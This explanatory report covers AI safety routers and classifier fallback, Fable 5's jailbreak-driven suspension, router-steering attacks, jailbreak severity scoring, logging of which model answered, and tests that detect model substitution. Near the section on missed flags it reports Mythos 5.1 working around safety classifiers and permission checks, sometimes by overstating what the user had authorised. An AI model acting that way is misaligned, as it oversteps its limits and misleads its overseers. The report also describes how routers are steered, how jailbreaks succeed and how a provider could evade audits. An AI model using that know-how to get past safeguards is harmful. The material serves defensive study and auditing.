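The dates support that estimate. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and introduced the new biology classifier on 6 August, just over eight weeks later. If it had held the model back until then, users outside the trusted programmes would have had to wait, even to use it for coding or writing. These users gained only about five and a half weeks of access, because Anthropic suspended the model from 12 June to 1 July, but it couldn't have planned for that.

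The reply is weaker for harms that a delay would have prevented. A programmer switched to another model midway through a task might have preferred to use Opus from the start, and a customer who paid for a blocked request was worse off than if Fable 5 hadn't existed.

The argument also weakens with time. It can justify crude safeguards at launch, but if the same errors continue for a year, the developer needs to explain why it hasn't corrected them. Anthropic's August rewrite was a substantial correction for biology. The company also promised improvements on the coding errors it introduced in July, but gave no comparable figure.

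### What an outsider would need to know

In the opening example, the classifier raises 101 false alarms for every harmful request it catches. The router therefore does more good than harm if each correct flag prevents more than 101 times the loss from an average false alarm. An outsider would need these figures to apply this test to a real router.

| Figure needed | What Anthropic and OpenAI have published |
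|---|---|
| How many requests, sessions and accounts the router switches, by subject | Under 5% of sessions for Fable 5 at launch, with all subjects combined; a "very small portion" of traffic for GPT-5.3-Codex |
| What share of those switches were right, according to independent reviewers | No figure in their launch posts or help pages |
| How many users meet the router constantly | Warnings to security workers and biologists, without numbers |
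| How many harmful requests it misses | Results from selected attack tests |
| How much worse the second model's answers are for harmless users it switches | General comparisons of the models, but not on the flagged requests |
| How much harm a missed request would add | Tests of what the models can do, but no estimate of the resulting harm |

The companies could publish most of the first three without helping attackers, because none of them requires revealing a threshold or an example of a request that got through. The last would still be a matter of judgement even with complete data.

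The classifier could be worth using even if its safety margin is too wide, so judging the margin requires comparing results before and after it was widened. If the classifier had originally flagged 0.5% of harmless requests and caught 985 harmful ones, widening the margin to flag 1% would have caught five more and added about 50,000 false alarms. That is about 10,000 false alarms for each additional harmful request caught, compared with an average of 101 for the classifier as a whole.

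## Whether users can change where a request is sent

A router that rarely misjudges ordinary requests may still do badly against someone who is trying to mislead it. If the router exists to save money, an attacker may try to get the expensive model, or to push a request towards a cheaper model that refuses less. If it exists for safety, the developer wants the attacker's request to go to the weaker model, so the attacker tries to keep it with the strong one.

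### Steering a router that saves money

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, attacked four routers from the RouteLLM project, which chose between a strong model, GPT-4o, and a cheap one, Mixtral 8x7B. They set each router to send half of the questions to GPT-4o, then altered the questions and counted how many went to the other model. The attacker was assumed to know the router's inner workings fully in some attacks, to see only its scores in others, and to have no access to it in the rest.

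The paper reports an average success rate above 80%, but that figure matches only the results for attempts to reach the expensive model. The table shows averages across the nine combinations of router and attack for which the paper gives detailed results.

| What the attacker wanted | Test questions | Average success | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move questions from the weak model to the strong one | 100 school maths problems | 80% | 41% to 99% |
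| Move questions from the strong model to the weak one | The same problems | 47% | 9% to 95% |
| Move harmful requests to the weak model | 250 harmful prompts | 33% | 6% to 92% |

Zhang and colleagues think the difference arises because altering a question tends to make it look more complicated, and these routers send complicated questions to the strong model. A few attempts to steer requests to Mixtral instead sent more of them to GPT-4o.

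At worst, these attacks double the use of the strong model, since half of the questions were already going there. At the prices in the earlier example, the average cost would rise from 5.5 units to 10. The person asking also gets better answers, and with one router the score on the maths problems rose from 38 to about 58 out of 100. A subscriber on a flat fee might welcome that, but GPT-5 users could do much the same openly by asking ChatGPT to think hard, and usage limits cap how much anyone can use. A customer who pays by use would raise their own bill. Zhang and colleagues therefore imagine an attacker who intercepts other people's questions, though someone in that position could do more serious harm than raising the cost of the answers.

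Sending harmful requests to a model that is more likely to answer them is more serious. On its own, the cheaper model, Mixtral, gave harmful answers to 76% of the prompts, and the more expensive GPT-4o to 10.4%. The routed systems gave harmful answers to between 40% and 45% even without an attack, because half of the prompts went to Mixtral. The most successful attack raised one system's rate from 42.8% to 73.4%, about as large an increase as adding Mixtral to GPT-4o had caused. An operator could prevent most of both increases by holding the cheaper model to the same safety standard as the expensive one.

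### Detecting the attempt

Zhang and colleagues also built a detector that compares each incoming question with four ordinary ones and blocks it if most comparisons suggest tampering. This takes about 0.009 seconds, less than any of the four routers takes to choose. The detector caught nearly all the attacks. The paper gives the average false positive rate as below 2.5% in the introduction and below 4% in the conclusion.

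If one question in 1,000 were an attack, a 4% false-alarm rate would mean blocking about 40 harmless questions for each attack stopped. When the only danger is a higher bill, the operator would do better to send suspicious questions to the cheap model than to block them, because harmless users would still get an answer.

The detector is also weaker against attackers who know how it works. Those with full knowledge of both the detector and the router succeeded in 26% to 32% of cases, although those who could see only the detector's scores failed. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested the detector on the same three kinds of attack, so a new kind might succeed more often. The other defences they tried were worse. A vote among all four routers hardly helped, because an attack that worked on one usually worked on the others, and a general-purpose filter flagged almost every ordinary question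 along with the attacks.

These experiments are good evidence that an attacker can easily mislead a router that judges only the text of a question, if the attacker can study the router first. They are much weaker evidence about commercial routers. RouteLLM's code is public, while ChatGPT's router was secret, kept changing, and also considered the type of conversation and the need for tools. Even the attack that assumed no access benefited from some, because the researchers prepared it using the same four routers they then tested it on.

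However, attacks often carried over from one router to another, so secrecy may not protect a commercial router for long. Zhang and colleagues repeat a 2025 claim by the security company Adversa AI that attackers could steer GPT-5's router towards a less secure model, but didn't test that router themselves. OpenAI has since removed automatic selection from most ChatGPT plans, so fewer plans now have a router to attack.

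### How a jailbreak report took Fable 5 offline

People began trying to get past Fable 5's classifiers almost as soon as Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. SecurityWeek reported that Pliny the Liberator, a hacker who specialises in jailbreaks, claimed to have "liberated" it. Separately, the US government learned of the Amazon report mentioned earlier, in which researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and write an exploit for one.

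The account of what happened next is disputed, or at least incomplete. According to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*, the White House AI adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. The same article repeats a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique, though the basis for the suspicion was unclear. Anthropic mentions neither the request nor the suspicion in its account of 30 June.

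On 12 June, the government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls to restrict access to advanced AI.

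Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and trained a new classifier to block what Amazon had found. On 26 June, the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes them as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

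Anthropic says the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases Fable 5 may give information too vague to help an attacker. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. They would also raise about 99 flags, which Anthropic's monitoring should detect. The figure covers only one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block new ones.

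### Who confirmed Anthropic's account

Anthropic's main defence was its finding, described earlier, that weaker models could do the same. It classed this jailbreak and the others reported by then as minor, meaning that they got past the classifiers for requests in the safety margin, or sometimes for ambiguous ones, but not for the core behaviour the classifiers exist to block.

The government's public statements don't address that claim. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". His statement confirms the approval, but not Anthropic's comparison with other models. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested both the old and new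 safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of their view, not a published evaluation.

The government's decision to lift the controls doesn't settle the matter either, because officials may have accepted that the finding was minor, or thought it serious but been satisfied with the new classifier. If the testing body did consider the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, the suspension is harder to justify on technical grounds.

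### What determined testers found

Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic tested it against an automated attacker that had 400 turns to complete a short hacking task and could restart or rewind whenever the classifiers blocked it. Fable 5 resisted the attacker better than Anthropic's earlier public models did. Most of the tasks were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of its live system on more complex, realistic tasks.

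The bounty programme described earlier produced no universal jailbreak, but SC Media reports a handful of successful narrower jailbreaks in its thousand or so hours. Anthropic concluded in the system card that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". It used nearly the same words for Fable 5.1 in September. It also reported then that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which leaves open whether there were serious jailbreaks below that level.

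The UK's AI Security Institute has had more success against OpenAI. The Decoder reports that it found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of work. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

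GPT-5.6 did no better by this measure. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article by the security vendor Penligent, cites OpenAI's system card as reporting that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbroken model also seemed to keep its full hacking ability. OpenAI said it had reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks. It also reported a tenfold increase in blocked activity for GPT-5.6 Sol, but experts evidently still got through.

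The institute had made only partial progress against Fable 5 by launch, so Fable 5 may be harder to break. Anthropic describes that test as brief and doesn't say how long it took, so it can't be compared fairly with the six hours for GPT-5.5.

The same institute found some kind of bypass for every system covered by its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which concerns models released between 2022 and October 2025. Computer Weekly reports that the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive generations. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by one of the institute's researchers, gave more detail:

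- Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content.
- Some models went from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.
- Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.
- A model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted.

Davies concludes that the improvement comes from engineering effort and that a more intelligent model isn't automatically safer. This supports developers' decision to put money and staff into classifiers. Still, a criminal group or a state can easily manage several hours of expert work, and copying a technique takes far less time than discovering it.

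### Rating a jailbreak

When Amazon's report arrived, neither Anthropic nor the government had an agreed way to judge how serious it was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates cybersecurity jailbreaks from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

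In a hypothetical case, a researcher gets Fable 5 to write working exploits for one kind of flaw found in several video-calling programs. The technique takes a skilled user a whole day, and the researcher reports it privately to Anthropic.

| Criterion | What earns a high score | The invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output takes even experts well beyond their existing tools | High, if no other available model can write these exploits |
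| Breadth | The technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | Low, but above zero because it works on more than one flaw |
| Ease of weaponisation | It quickly yields a working attack, without skilled prompting | Low |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | Zero while the researcher keeps it confidential |

Anthropic adds the four scores to get an initial level, which it can later raise but not lower. The invented case would probably start some way below critical. If the researcher posted the technique online, discoverability would rise to the maximum score. Anthropic could also raise the level at its discretion, for instance if one of the exploits used a critical, previously unknown flaw in software that hospitals everywhere rely on. But if another company released a model that wrote the same exploits for anyone who asked, the capability gain would fall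 to zero. The scoring would stop there, and the jailbreak would become CJS-0 however easy it was to use.

Amazon's finding would presumably also be CJS-0 if Anthropic is right about the weaker models. In that case, the government forced the suspension of a model over something rated informational on the scale. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale that gives this result, although its partners include the company that reported the problem.

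The comparison with existing tools is the weak point because so much depends on it. A developer that runs its own comparison can choose which models to include and how much effort to put into each. Governments would have more reason to trust the rating if someone else ran the comparison. Anthropic has promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and let them test the new safeguards independently, which would make an outside comparison easier.

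### When no flag is raised

A fallback protects against a request only if the classifier flags it. The success rates in Anthropic's Firefox test, 88.4% for the strong model and 8.8% for Opus 4.8, give a rough idea of the effect of missed flags. Suppose attackers make 1,000 such attempts on Fable 5. If the classifier flags them all, Opus 4.8 produces about 88 exploits, or fewer with its own safeguards on. If a jailbreak hides half of the attempts from the classifier, the total is about 486. If it hides all of them, the total is 884, the same as with no fallback.

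Choosing a weaker fallback would hardly help in the middle case. Fable 5 wrote 442 of the 486 exploits, so even a fallback that couldn't write exploits at all would remove only the other 44. Effort spent on catching disguised requests does far more good.

The same reasoning limits what Anthropic can claim for Fable 5.1. According to its system card, the model gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8, because the classifiers consistently fired in all the cybersecurity capability tests. That conclusion covers only attackers whose requests the classifiers flag. Anyone who avoids the flag gets a stronger model than before, since Mythos 5.1, which shares Fable 5.1's weights, wrote working exploits in 98% of the Firefox trials. Missed flags become more dangerous as models improve, which is a reasonable argument for the wider safety margin Anthropic chose for Fable 5.1.

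Longer attacks give the classifier more chances to detect them. If an operation needs ten steps and a jailbreak hides each step 90% of the time, the chance of hiding all ten is about 35%. The attacker can start again after a flag, but repeated failures take time, sometimes cost money, and may lead to the loss of the account. A universal jailbreak is more dangerous than a narrow one partly because it is more likely to work on every step.

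If no flag appears, the remaining safeguards are the model's training to refuse and Anthropic's review of stored conversations. The training is not entirely dependable. While monitoring its internal use, Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic reports that these and some related incidents made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and it found no sign that the model was pursuing a goal of its own.

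## How to establish which model gave an answer

A programmer tracing a fault, or a researcher checking a benchmark score, may need to know which model wrote an answer weeks later. The provider knows because its servers ran the model, and its customers can log what it tells them. Anyone else has to infer the model from the answers. The provider's evidence is the most exact, but customers have to trust the provider to report it accurately. Statistical tests require less trust, but they work on hundreds of answers together and reveal very little about any single answer.

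### What Anthropic's API reports

Each response from the Claude API has a `model` field with the name of the answering model, and a `stop_reason` field that explains why the answer ended. If a classifier blocked the request, the stop reason is `refusal`, and a further field gives the category. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, lists five:

- `cyber`, for help with hacking;
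- `bio`, for help with biological harm;
- `frontier_llm`, for help with building competing models;
- `reasoning_extraction`, for attempts to make the model write out its internal reasoning;
- `general_harms`, for other subjects that the usage policy covers.

The category is blank if a refusal fits none of these. The guide doesn't describe a field for the classifier's score, threshold or version, so a developer can learn that the hacking classifier flagged a request but not how close its score was to the threshold.

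A second model answers only if someone has arranged it, and the arrangement affects how easy the switch is to trace.

| Arrangement | Who picks the second model | What records the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic, default setting | Anthropic, according to the category | The response |
| Automatic, with a list | The developer, who names up to three models in order | The response |
| Anthropic's add-on for the developer's own program | The developer | The response, once the add-on has marked it |
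| The developer's own retry code | The developer | Two separate responses, which the developer has to link |

Under the default setting, Anthropic can change its recommendations without any action by the developer, who learns from the response which model took over. A company that has tested its product only with Opus 4.8 would do better to name that model. For Fable 5 and 5.1, the list of fallback models can contain only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*. In either automatic mode, an overloaded server produces an error instead of triggering a fallback.

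After an automatic fallback, the response contains a marker with the names of both models and the refusal category. The `usage.iterations` list also shows every attempt and its token count.

Even so, a program can easily log the wrong model. Many programs display an answer while the model is still writing it, and the first piece of data they receive names a model. If the classifier fires midway and Opus finishes the answer, that first piece will already have named Fable 5, so a program that checks nothing else will log Fable 5.

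After a fallback, Anthropic keeps a record for about an hour of which model served the conversation, and sends the next requests straight to that model. These later answers have no marker because no model refused on that turn, so a conversation might show only one marker even though Opus wrote twenty answers. When the hour is up, or possibly sooner, the service tries Fable 5 again, so one conversation can pass from Fable to Opus and back.

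*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), Anthropic's launch guide, told developers to build their statistics from the list of attempts rather than from the model they had requested. At that time, a block at the very start of a streamed answer produced no marker. The current guide describes one, so a log from June may be less complete than a log from November.

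Anthropic also advises developers to count refusals and fallback answers separately and to set an alert on the gap between them. But comparing the totals could miss failures. Suppose a classifier refuses 100 requests, the fallback answers 90 of them, and the other 10 get no answer. If Opus then answers 40 follow-up messages directly, the log will contain 130 fallback answers and 100 refusals, and the totals won't reveal the 10 failures. Developers can avoid this by matching each refusal to its own request.

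Other tools may record a refusal under a different name. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the model's page for Amazon Bedrock customers, describes the same `refusal` stop reason and category, and warns that refusal rates are "materially higher" than on earlier Claude models. Inspect, a testing tool from UK AISI (the AI Security Institute), records the stop reason as `content_filter` when no fallback has answered. In logs combined from Bedrock and Inspect, the two terms can therefore describe the same event.

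### What OpenAI's products have reported

During the Codex rerouting of February 2026, API logs listed GPT-5.2 as the answering model, but OpenAI mentions no category or reason listed with it, so programmers may have had to guess why it answered. Under OpenAI's later system for GPT-5.6, users choose the substitute model themselves, so they have less to work out afterward.

In September 2025, the data underlying a ChatGPT conversation showed which model had answered, although the screen did not. Lex's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (2025) used this data from 48 exchanges. In those that had been switched to another model, the `model_slug` field contained `gpt-5-chat-safety`, and another field recorded that an automatic switcher had been on.

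Lex's data is fairly good evidence of which model answered, since it comes from OpenAI's own labels, but much weaker evidence of what triggered the switch. Lex compares "Distil that last reply for me", which stayed with GPT-5, with "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me", which was switched to another model (Nexus was the user's name for ChatGPT). The praise may have caused the switch, but so may something earlier in the conversation. Lex is also pseudonymous and used another language model to sort the data.

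Claude's apps now label answers when the model was switched, which is enough for the person reading. A company with 500 employees can't easily search everyone's chat windows for labels, so it needs a log of which model gave each answer.

### How long the provider keeps the evidence

Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days by default, on its own services and on other companies' clouds. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists these models, including Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and their Mythos counterparts.

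Anthropic stores conversations with its Covered Models because some attacks are visible only across many requests. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in certain cases, such as when an automated system has flagged it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

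Many business customers objected. A hospital or law firm may have negotiated a zero-retention agreement because it had promised its own clients that no outside company would store their information. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned in June 2026 that the new rule overrode such agreements and that customers couldn't opt out. A strict access log doesn't resolve this objection, because thieves can still steal stored data and courts can order its disclosure, even if few employees may read it.

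Anthropic partly relaxed its data retention requirement when it launched Fable 5.1. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* describes the new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers store the monitoring data themselves. The headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change, since 30-day retention was still the default in late November. Anthropic offers eligible customers zero retention for their internal applications, but only while it introduces the new system. OpenAI had announced an alternative in August, which CX Today describes as a way to monitor for misuse without keeping prompts and outputs.

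Anthropic keeps this data for its own safety work, and neither of its retention pages describes how a customer could look up an old routing decision. If a fault appears 40 days after the request, Anthropic has probably deleted the conversation. Under zero retention, the customer's log may be the only detailed record from the start.

A routing log can record two model names, a category and a time without storing the conversation. These details reveal far less than a prompt does, so a company could delete its prompts after 30 days and keep the log for years. The log still needs protection, because a list of 12 `cyber` flags beside an employee's name could harm that person even if every flag was a false alarm. Replacing names with codes and restricting who can match the codes to names would reduce the risk. The law may also set minimum retention periods for some uses.

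### What a sufficient record contains

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. It defines common field names so that different tools can read each other's logs. The table compares a sufficient routing record with what Anthropic's API supplies and with OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI as of 2025.

| Item | Can a developer get it with Anthropic's API? | Standard OpenTelemetry field? |
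|---|---|---|
| Requested model | Yes, from the developer's own request | `gen_ai.request.model` |
| Answering model and version | Yes, for every attempt | `gen_ai.response.model` |
| Router and classifier version | No | None |
| Category flagged | Yes, though it may be blank | None; `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` can hold only the stop reason |
| Threshold or policy in force | Not the threshold; the developer can save a dated copy of the public rules | None |
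| Time | Yes | Built in |
| Account tier | From the developer's own account records | None |
| Tools used | Yes, including calls that the block cut off | `gen_ai.tool.name` |
| Whether the user was told | Only from the developer's own product | None |

Developers can fill the gaps in OpenTelemetry with their own fields and keep a full record, but two companies will probably name the same item differently. The standard also assumes that one model writes each response, which is wrong when a service switches models partway through an answer. Recording each attempt as a separate event solves this.

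The developer needs a record of each model call, because a session can involve several models. Bricken and colleagues explain that when an agent runs several helper agents, only the one that receives a refusal moves to the fallback model, while the rest stay on Fable 5. Retry buttons and background tasks often build their own requests, so a developer can easily forget to configure fallback or logging for one of them.

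A model's name also may not identify the exact system that gave an answer. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) argues that even when providers are honest, their ordinary operations can mean that a name no longer refers to the same system. For example, a provider might update the software that runs a model without changing the model's name.

*Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) tests an identity check based on a hash, a short code calculated from a list of a system's parts. The hash changes if any listed part changes. When the experimenters changed an unlisted part, between 15.8% and 100% of the outputs changed, yet the check passed every time. When they reworded a listed instruction, the check failed even though the system made all the same decisions. A record can therefore reveal changes only in the parts it covers, and can't show whether those changes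 affected the system's decisions.

Customers can't see the classifiers, so only the provider can fill the two gaps in the API column. Anthropic could do this at little risk by adding a meaningless label, such as "classifier 14", to each response. Customers could then tell whether the same classifier had processed two requests.

### An agent that changes models halfway through a task

In a hypothetical case, an online shop's coding agent runs on Fable 5 with automatic fallback. On Monday an engineer asks it to change how long customers stay logged in, a change that affects 12 files. The agent has edited seven when it opens an old security report in the same folder. The hacking classifier fires while the agent is writing the instruction to edit the eighth file. Opus 4.8 takes over and edits the last four. The engineer approves the result, and on Wednesday customers begin losing their shopping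 baskets because the eighth file still has the old time limit.

Anthropic's rules for streamed answers make such a gap possible, because Opus receives the text that Fable 5 has already written but not an unfinished instruction to a tool. If Fable 5 had just written that it was updating the basket file, Opus could easily have assumed that the edit was done.

If the shop logged only the requested model, its records would list Fable 5 for all 12 files. The table shows what each additional logged item would add.

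| Item | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Requested model | The team knows that nobody chose Opus for this task | Opus's name in the log could look like an employee's choice |
| Answering model for each attempt | Fable 5 wrote the first seven edits and Opus the last four | The team blames Fable 5 for everything |
| Category | `cyber` points towards the old security report | The team doesn't know what kind of material to look for |
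| Classifier version and policy | The team can tell whether a rerun meets the same classifier | If a rerun doesn't switch, the classifier may have changed, or the agent may have taken a different path |
| Time | The switch falls between the seventh and ninth edits | The team can't match the switch to the file history |
| Account tier | The team can check whether it had trusted access that should have allowed the work | A lapsed approval looks the same as a false alarm |
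| Tools used | The eighth edit started but never ran | Opus seems to have decided to skip the file |
| Whether the user was told | The team knows whether the engineer had reason to check the handover | Nobody can judge fairly whether the engineer was careless |

With all of these, the team can see that the fault occurred at the handover, but it can't be sure that the handover caused it, because Fable 5 might have missed the file anyway. To find out, the team could restore the code to its state on Monday and repeat the task 20 times with Fable 5 throughout, 20 times with Opus throughout and 20 times with a switch at the eighth file. If the agent missed the file once with each model alone and nine times with the switch, the handover would be the likely cause. This test requires the original conversation as well as the routing log, so a team that deletes its prompts quickly won't be able to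 run it.

### Why a model's own answer proves little

Asking a model what it is can fail to identify the exact version. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked several open models about their identity 500 times each. The models gave only their family name and developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. When asked about their size or whether their weights were compressed, they answered correctly less than 5% of the time.

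A model's answer about its own identity is also easy to change. In tests, models from other companies usually said they were LLaMA, made by Meta, when a hidden instruction told them so. A dishonest provider could detect questions about identity and send only those to the genuine model. Even an honest "I'm Claude" wouldn't show whether the answer came from Fable 5 or Opus 4.8.

### Comparing answers with a reference model

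Statistical tests look at how a model writes instead of what it claims to be. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared a set of answers from an API with a set from a trusted copy of the same model. They asked both to continue 25 passages from Wikipedia, in five languages, about ten times each. For every pair of continuations of the same passage, they counted the positions where the same token appeared, then calculated

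distance = average matches within the reference set + average matches within the API's set − 2 × average matches between the sets.

Suppose two continuations from the same source match in 12 places on average. If the API runs the reference model, a continuation from the API and one from the reference model should also match in about 12 places, and the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 12 = 0. If they match in only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To judge whether 6 could be due to chance, the test repeatedly draws both sets of continuations from the reference model and checks how often the distance is at least that large. It flags the API if this happens less than 5% of the time.

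The test's median power, meaning the share of altered models it catches, was 77.4% against compressed or watermarked versions of a model. Outright replacement was easier to detect. The test caught every swap between unrelated models, and about 75% of swaps between some close relatives in the Llama family.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar each, and 11 behaved differently from the weights Meta had released. A provider can run the right model but compress its weights or make a mistake in its settings, so these differences don't mean that the providers were cheating.

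Cai and colleagues showed that a provider could evade the test by mixing answers from a compressed model into answers from the original. When 20% came from the compressed version, the test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest provider. Other methods also failed to detect compression reliably. Classifiers trained to tell compressed from original models were right about half the time, no better than guessing. On MMLU, the exam questions used in several router studies, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its compressed version 77.8%.

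Log probabilities, which record how likely the model rated each token, give stronger evidence because they shift noticeably when the model's weights change. But they also vary slightly between machines, and an auditor needs a copy of the model to compare them with. In March 2025, Anthropic's API didn't provide them, and OpenAI's provided them for only the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposed a test that needs only one API answer per prompt. For each prompt, the auditor generates many answers with the reference model, scores them alongside the API's answer and notes where the API's answer ranks. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so they probably differ if the API's answers keep ranking near one end over many prompts. The auditor can use ordinary questions and ask each one once, which makes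 the audit harder for the provider to recognise.

### Two tests from 2026

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tried to separate a changed model from changed settings. Honest providers use different settings, such as a higher temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. A new setting tends to make all the answers a little more surprising to the reference model, while a substitute that answers one request in ten produces a few very surprising answers among normal ones. The test therefore works in three steps:

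1. It measures how surprising each answer is to the reference model, compared with that model's typical answers.
2. It finds the single temperature that best fits the whole batch, which removes most of the effect of the provider's settings.
3. It counts the answers that are still extreme, and flags the provider if there are more than honest settings would explain.

In one version of the test, the limit was 7 extreme answers out of 200. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 services that the researchers had classed as honest. They then simulated dishonest services by mixing in answers from other models. The table shows how often the test detected a substitute for the open model Qwen3.8-27B, with 200 requests and long answers.

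| Substitute | 5% of answers | 10% of answers | 25% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another company's model | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| The same previous release, from its developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows are for the same substitute, so how a host runs a model can affect the test result as much as the model itself. A flag also doesn't prove substitution, because the test nearly always flagged one service that ran the advertised model but added its own instructions to every request.

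Neither of the two older tests detected anything on short answers with 10% substitution and the same allowance for honest settings. Mei and colleagues had to adapt both tests for the comparison, so they may do better under the conditions they were designed for. But the result fits Cai and colleagues' findings and suggests that older tests can't both allow for honest variation and detect occasional switches.

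*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents a test called IRIS, which asks a model for random digits or coin flips. Language models are bad at producing random sequences, and each has its own biases, such as favouring certain digits or avoiding long runs. IRIS learns the biases of many models, then estimates what share of an API's answers came from a substitute and which model it was.

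The simulation covered 272 pairs of advertised and substitute models, drawn from 17 commercial and open models. With 80 queries and 30% of answers substituted, IRIS caught an average of 85% of cases across 218 of the pairs, and falsely flagged honest services 1.7% of the time. The models in the other 54 pairs, some of them closely related, were too similar to test reliably. IRIS also distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same open model. This sensitivity helps a researcher who needs identical conditions, but may make the test too strict for a customer who only wants to know whether a provider is cheating.

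These tests are most useful against resellers, because a customer can compare a reseller's answers with the original provider's. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey of unofficial services in which about 45.8% failed an identity check, including one that sold "GPT-5" but seemed to run a small Chinese model. Checking the original provider is much harder. API-TAIL needs the model's weights, which Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish for their leading models, and the other tests need samples from a source the auditor trusts. For Fable 5, that source would ultimately be Anthropic. An outsider can compare this month's answers with last month's, but a difference would show only that something had changed.

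### Why rare switches are hard to catch

A substitute model that wrote only 1% of the answers would contribute about two in a sample of 200. With a limit of 7 extreme answers, the test would almost never flag it, however strange those two were. Collecting more answers helps, but the number needed rises quickly as substitutions become rarer.

Let ε be the share of requests that go to the substitute, and q the chance that one of the substitute's answers gives it away. The chance of seeing at least one such answer in m queries is

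1 − (1 − εq)ᵐ.

If q is 50%, a 95% chance of detection requires about 20 queries when 30% of requests are switched, 600 when 1% are, and 20,000 when 0.03% are. The 0.03% rate was Anthropic's estimate for its hidden safeguard in Fable 5.

Those figures assume that the genuine model never gives an answer that looks like the substitute's. If it does so once in 1,000 queries, then 20,000 queries would produce about 20 such answers and only 3 from the substitute itself, and the auditor couldn't tell them apart. A switch that is ten times rarer would then take about 100 times as many queries to detect.

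The formula also assumes that switches happen at random, as does the main analysis of IRIS, but safety routers switch according to the subject of the request. A request for random digits will almost never trigger Fable 5's hacking classifier, so IRIS could detect only Fable 5 even if Opus answered every question about exploits. An auditor who suspects that a particular subject triggers switches should ask about that subject. If the service switches nearly all such requests, ε is close to 1 and about six queries may be enough.

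This has its own difficulties. The auditor needs to know how the requested model would have answered those questions, and for Fable 5 the best reference is Mythos 5, which the public can't use. Asking dozens of questions about exploits may also get the auditor's account restricted. And if the provider routes by account, a test from a new account won't show how it routes a customer it has flagged, so that customer would have to run the test.

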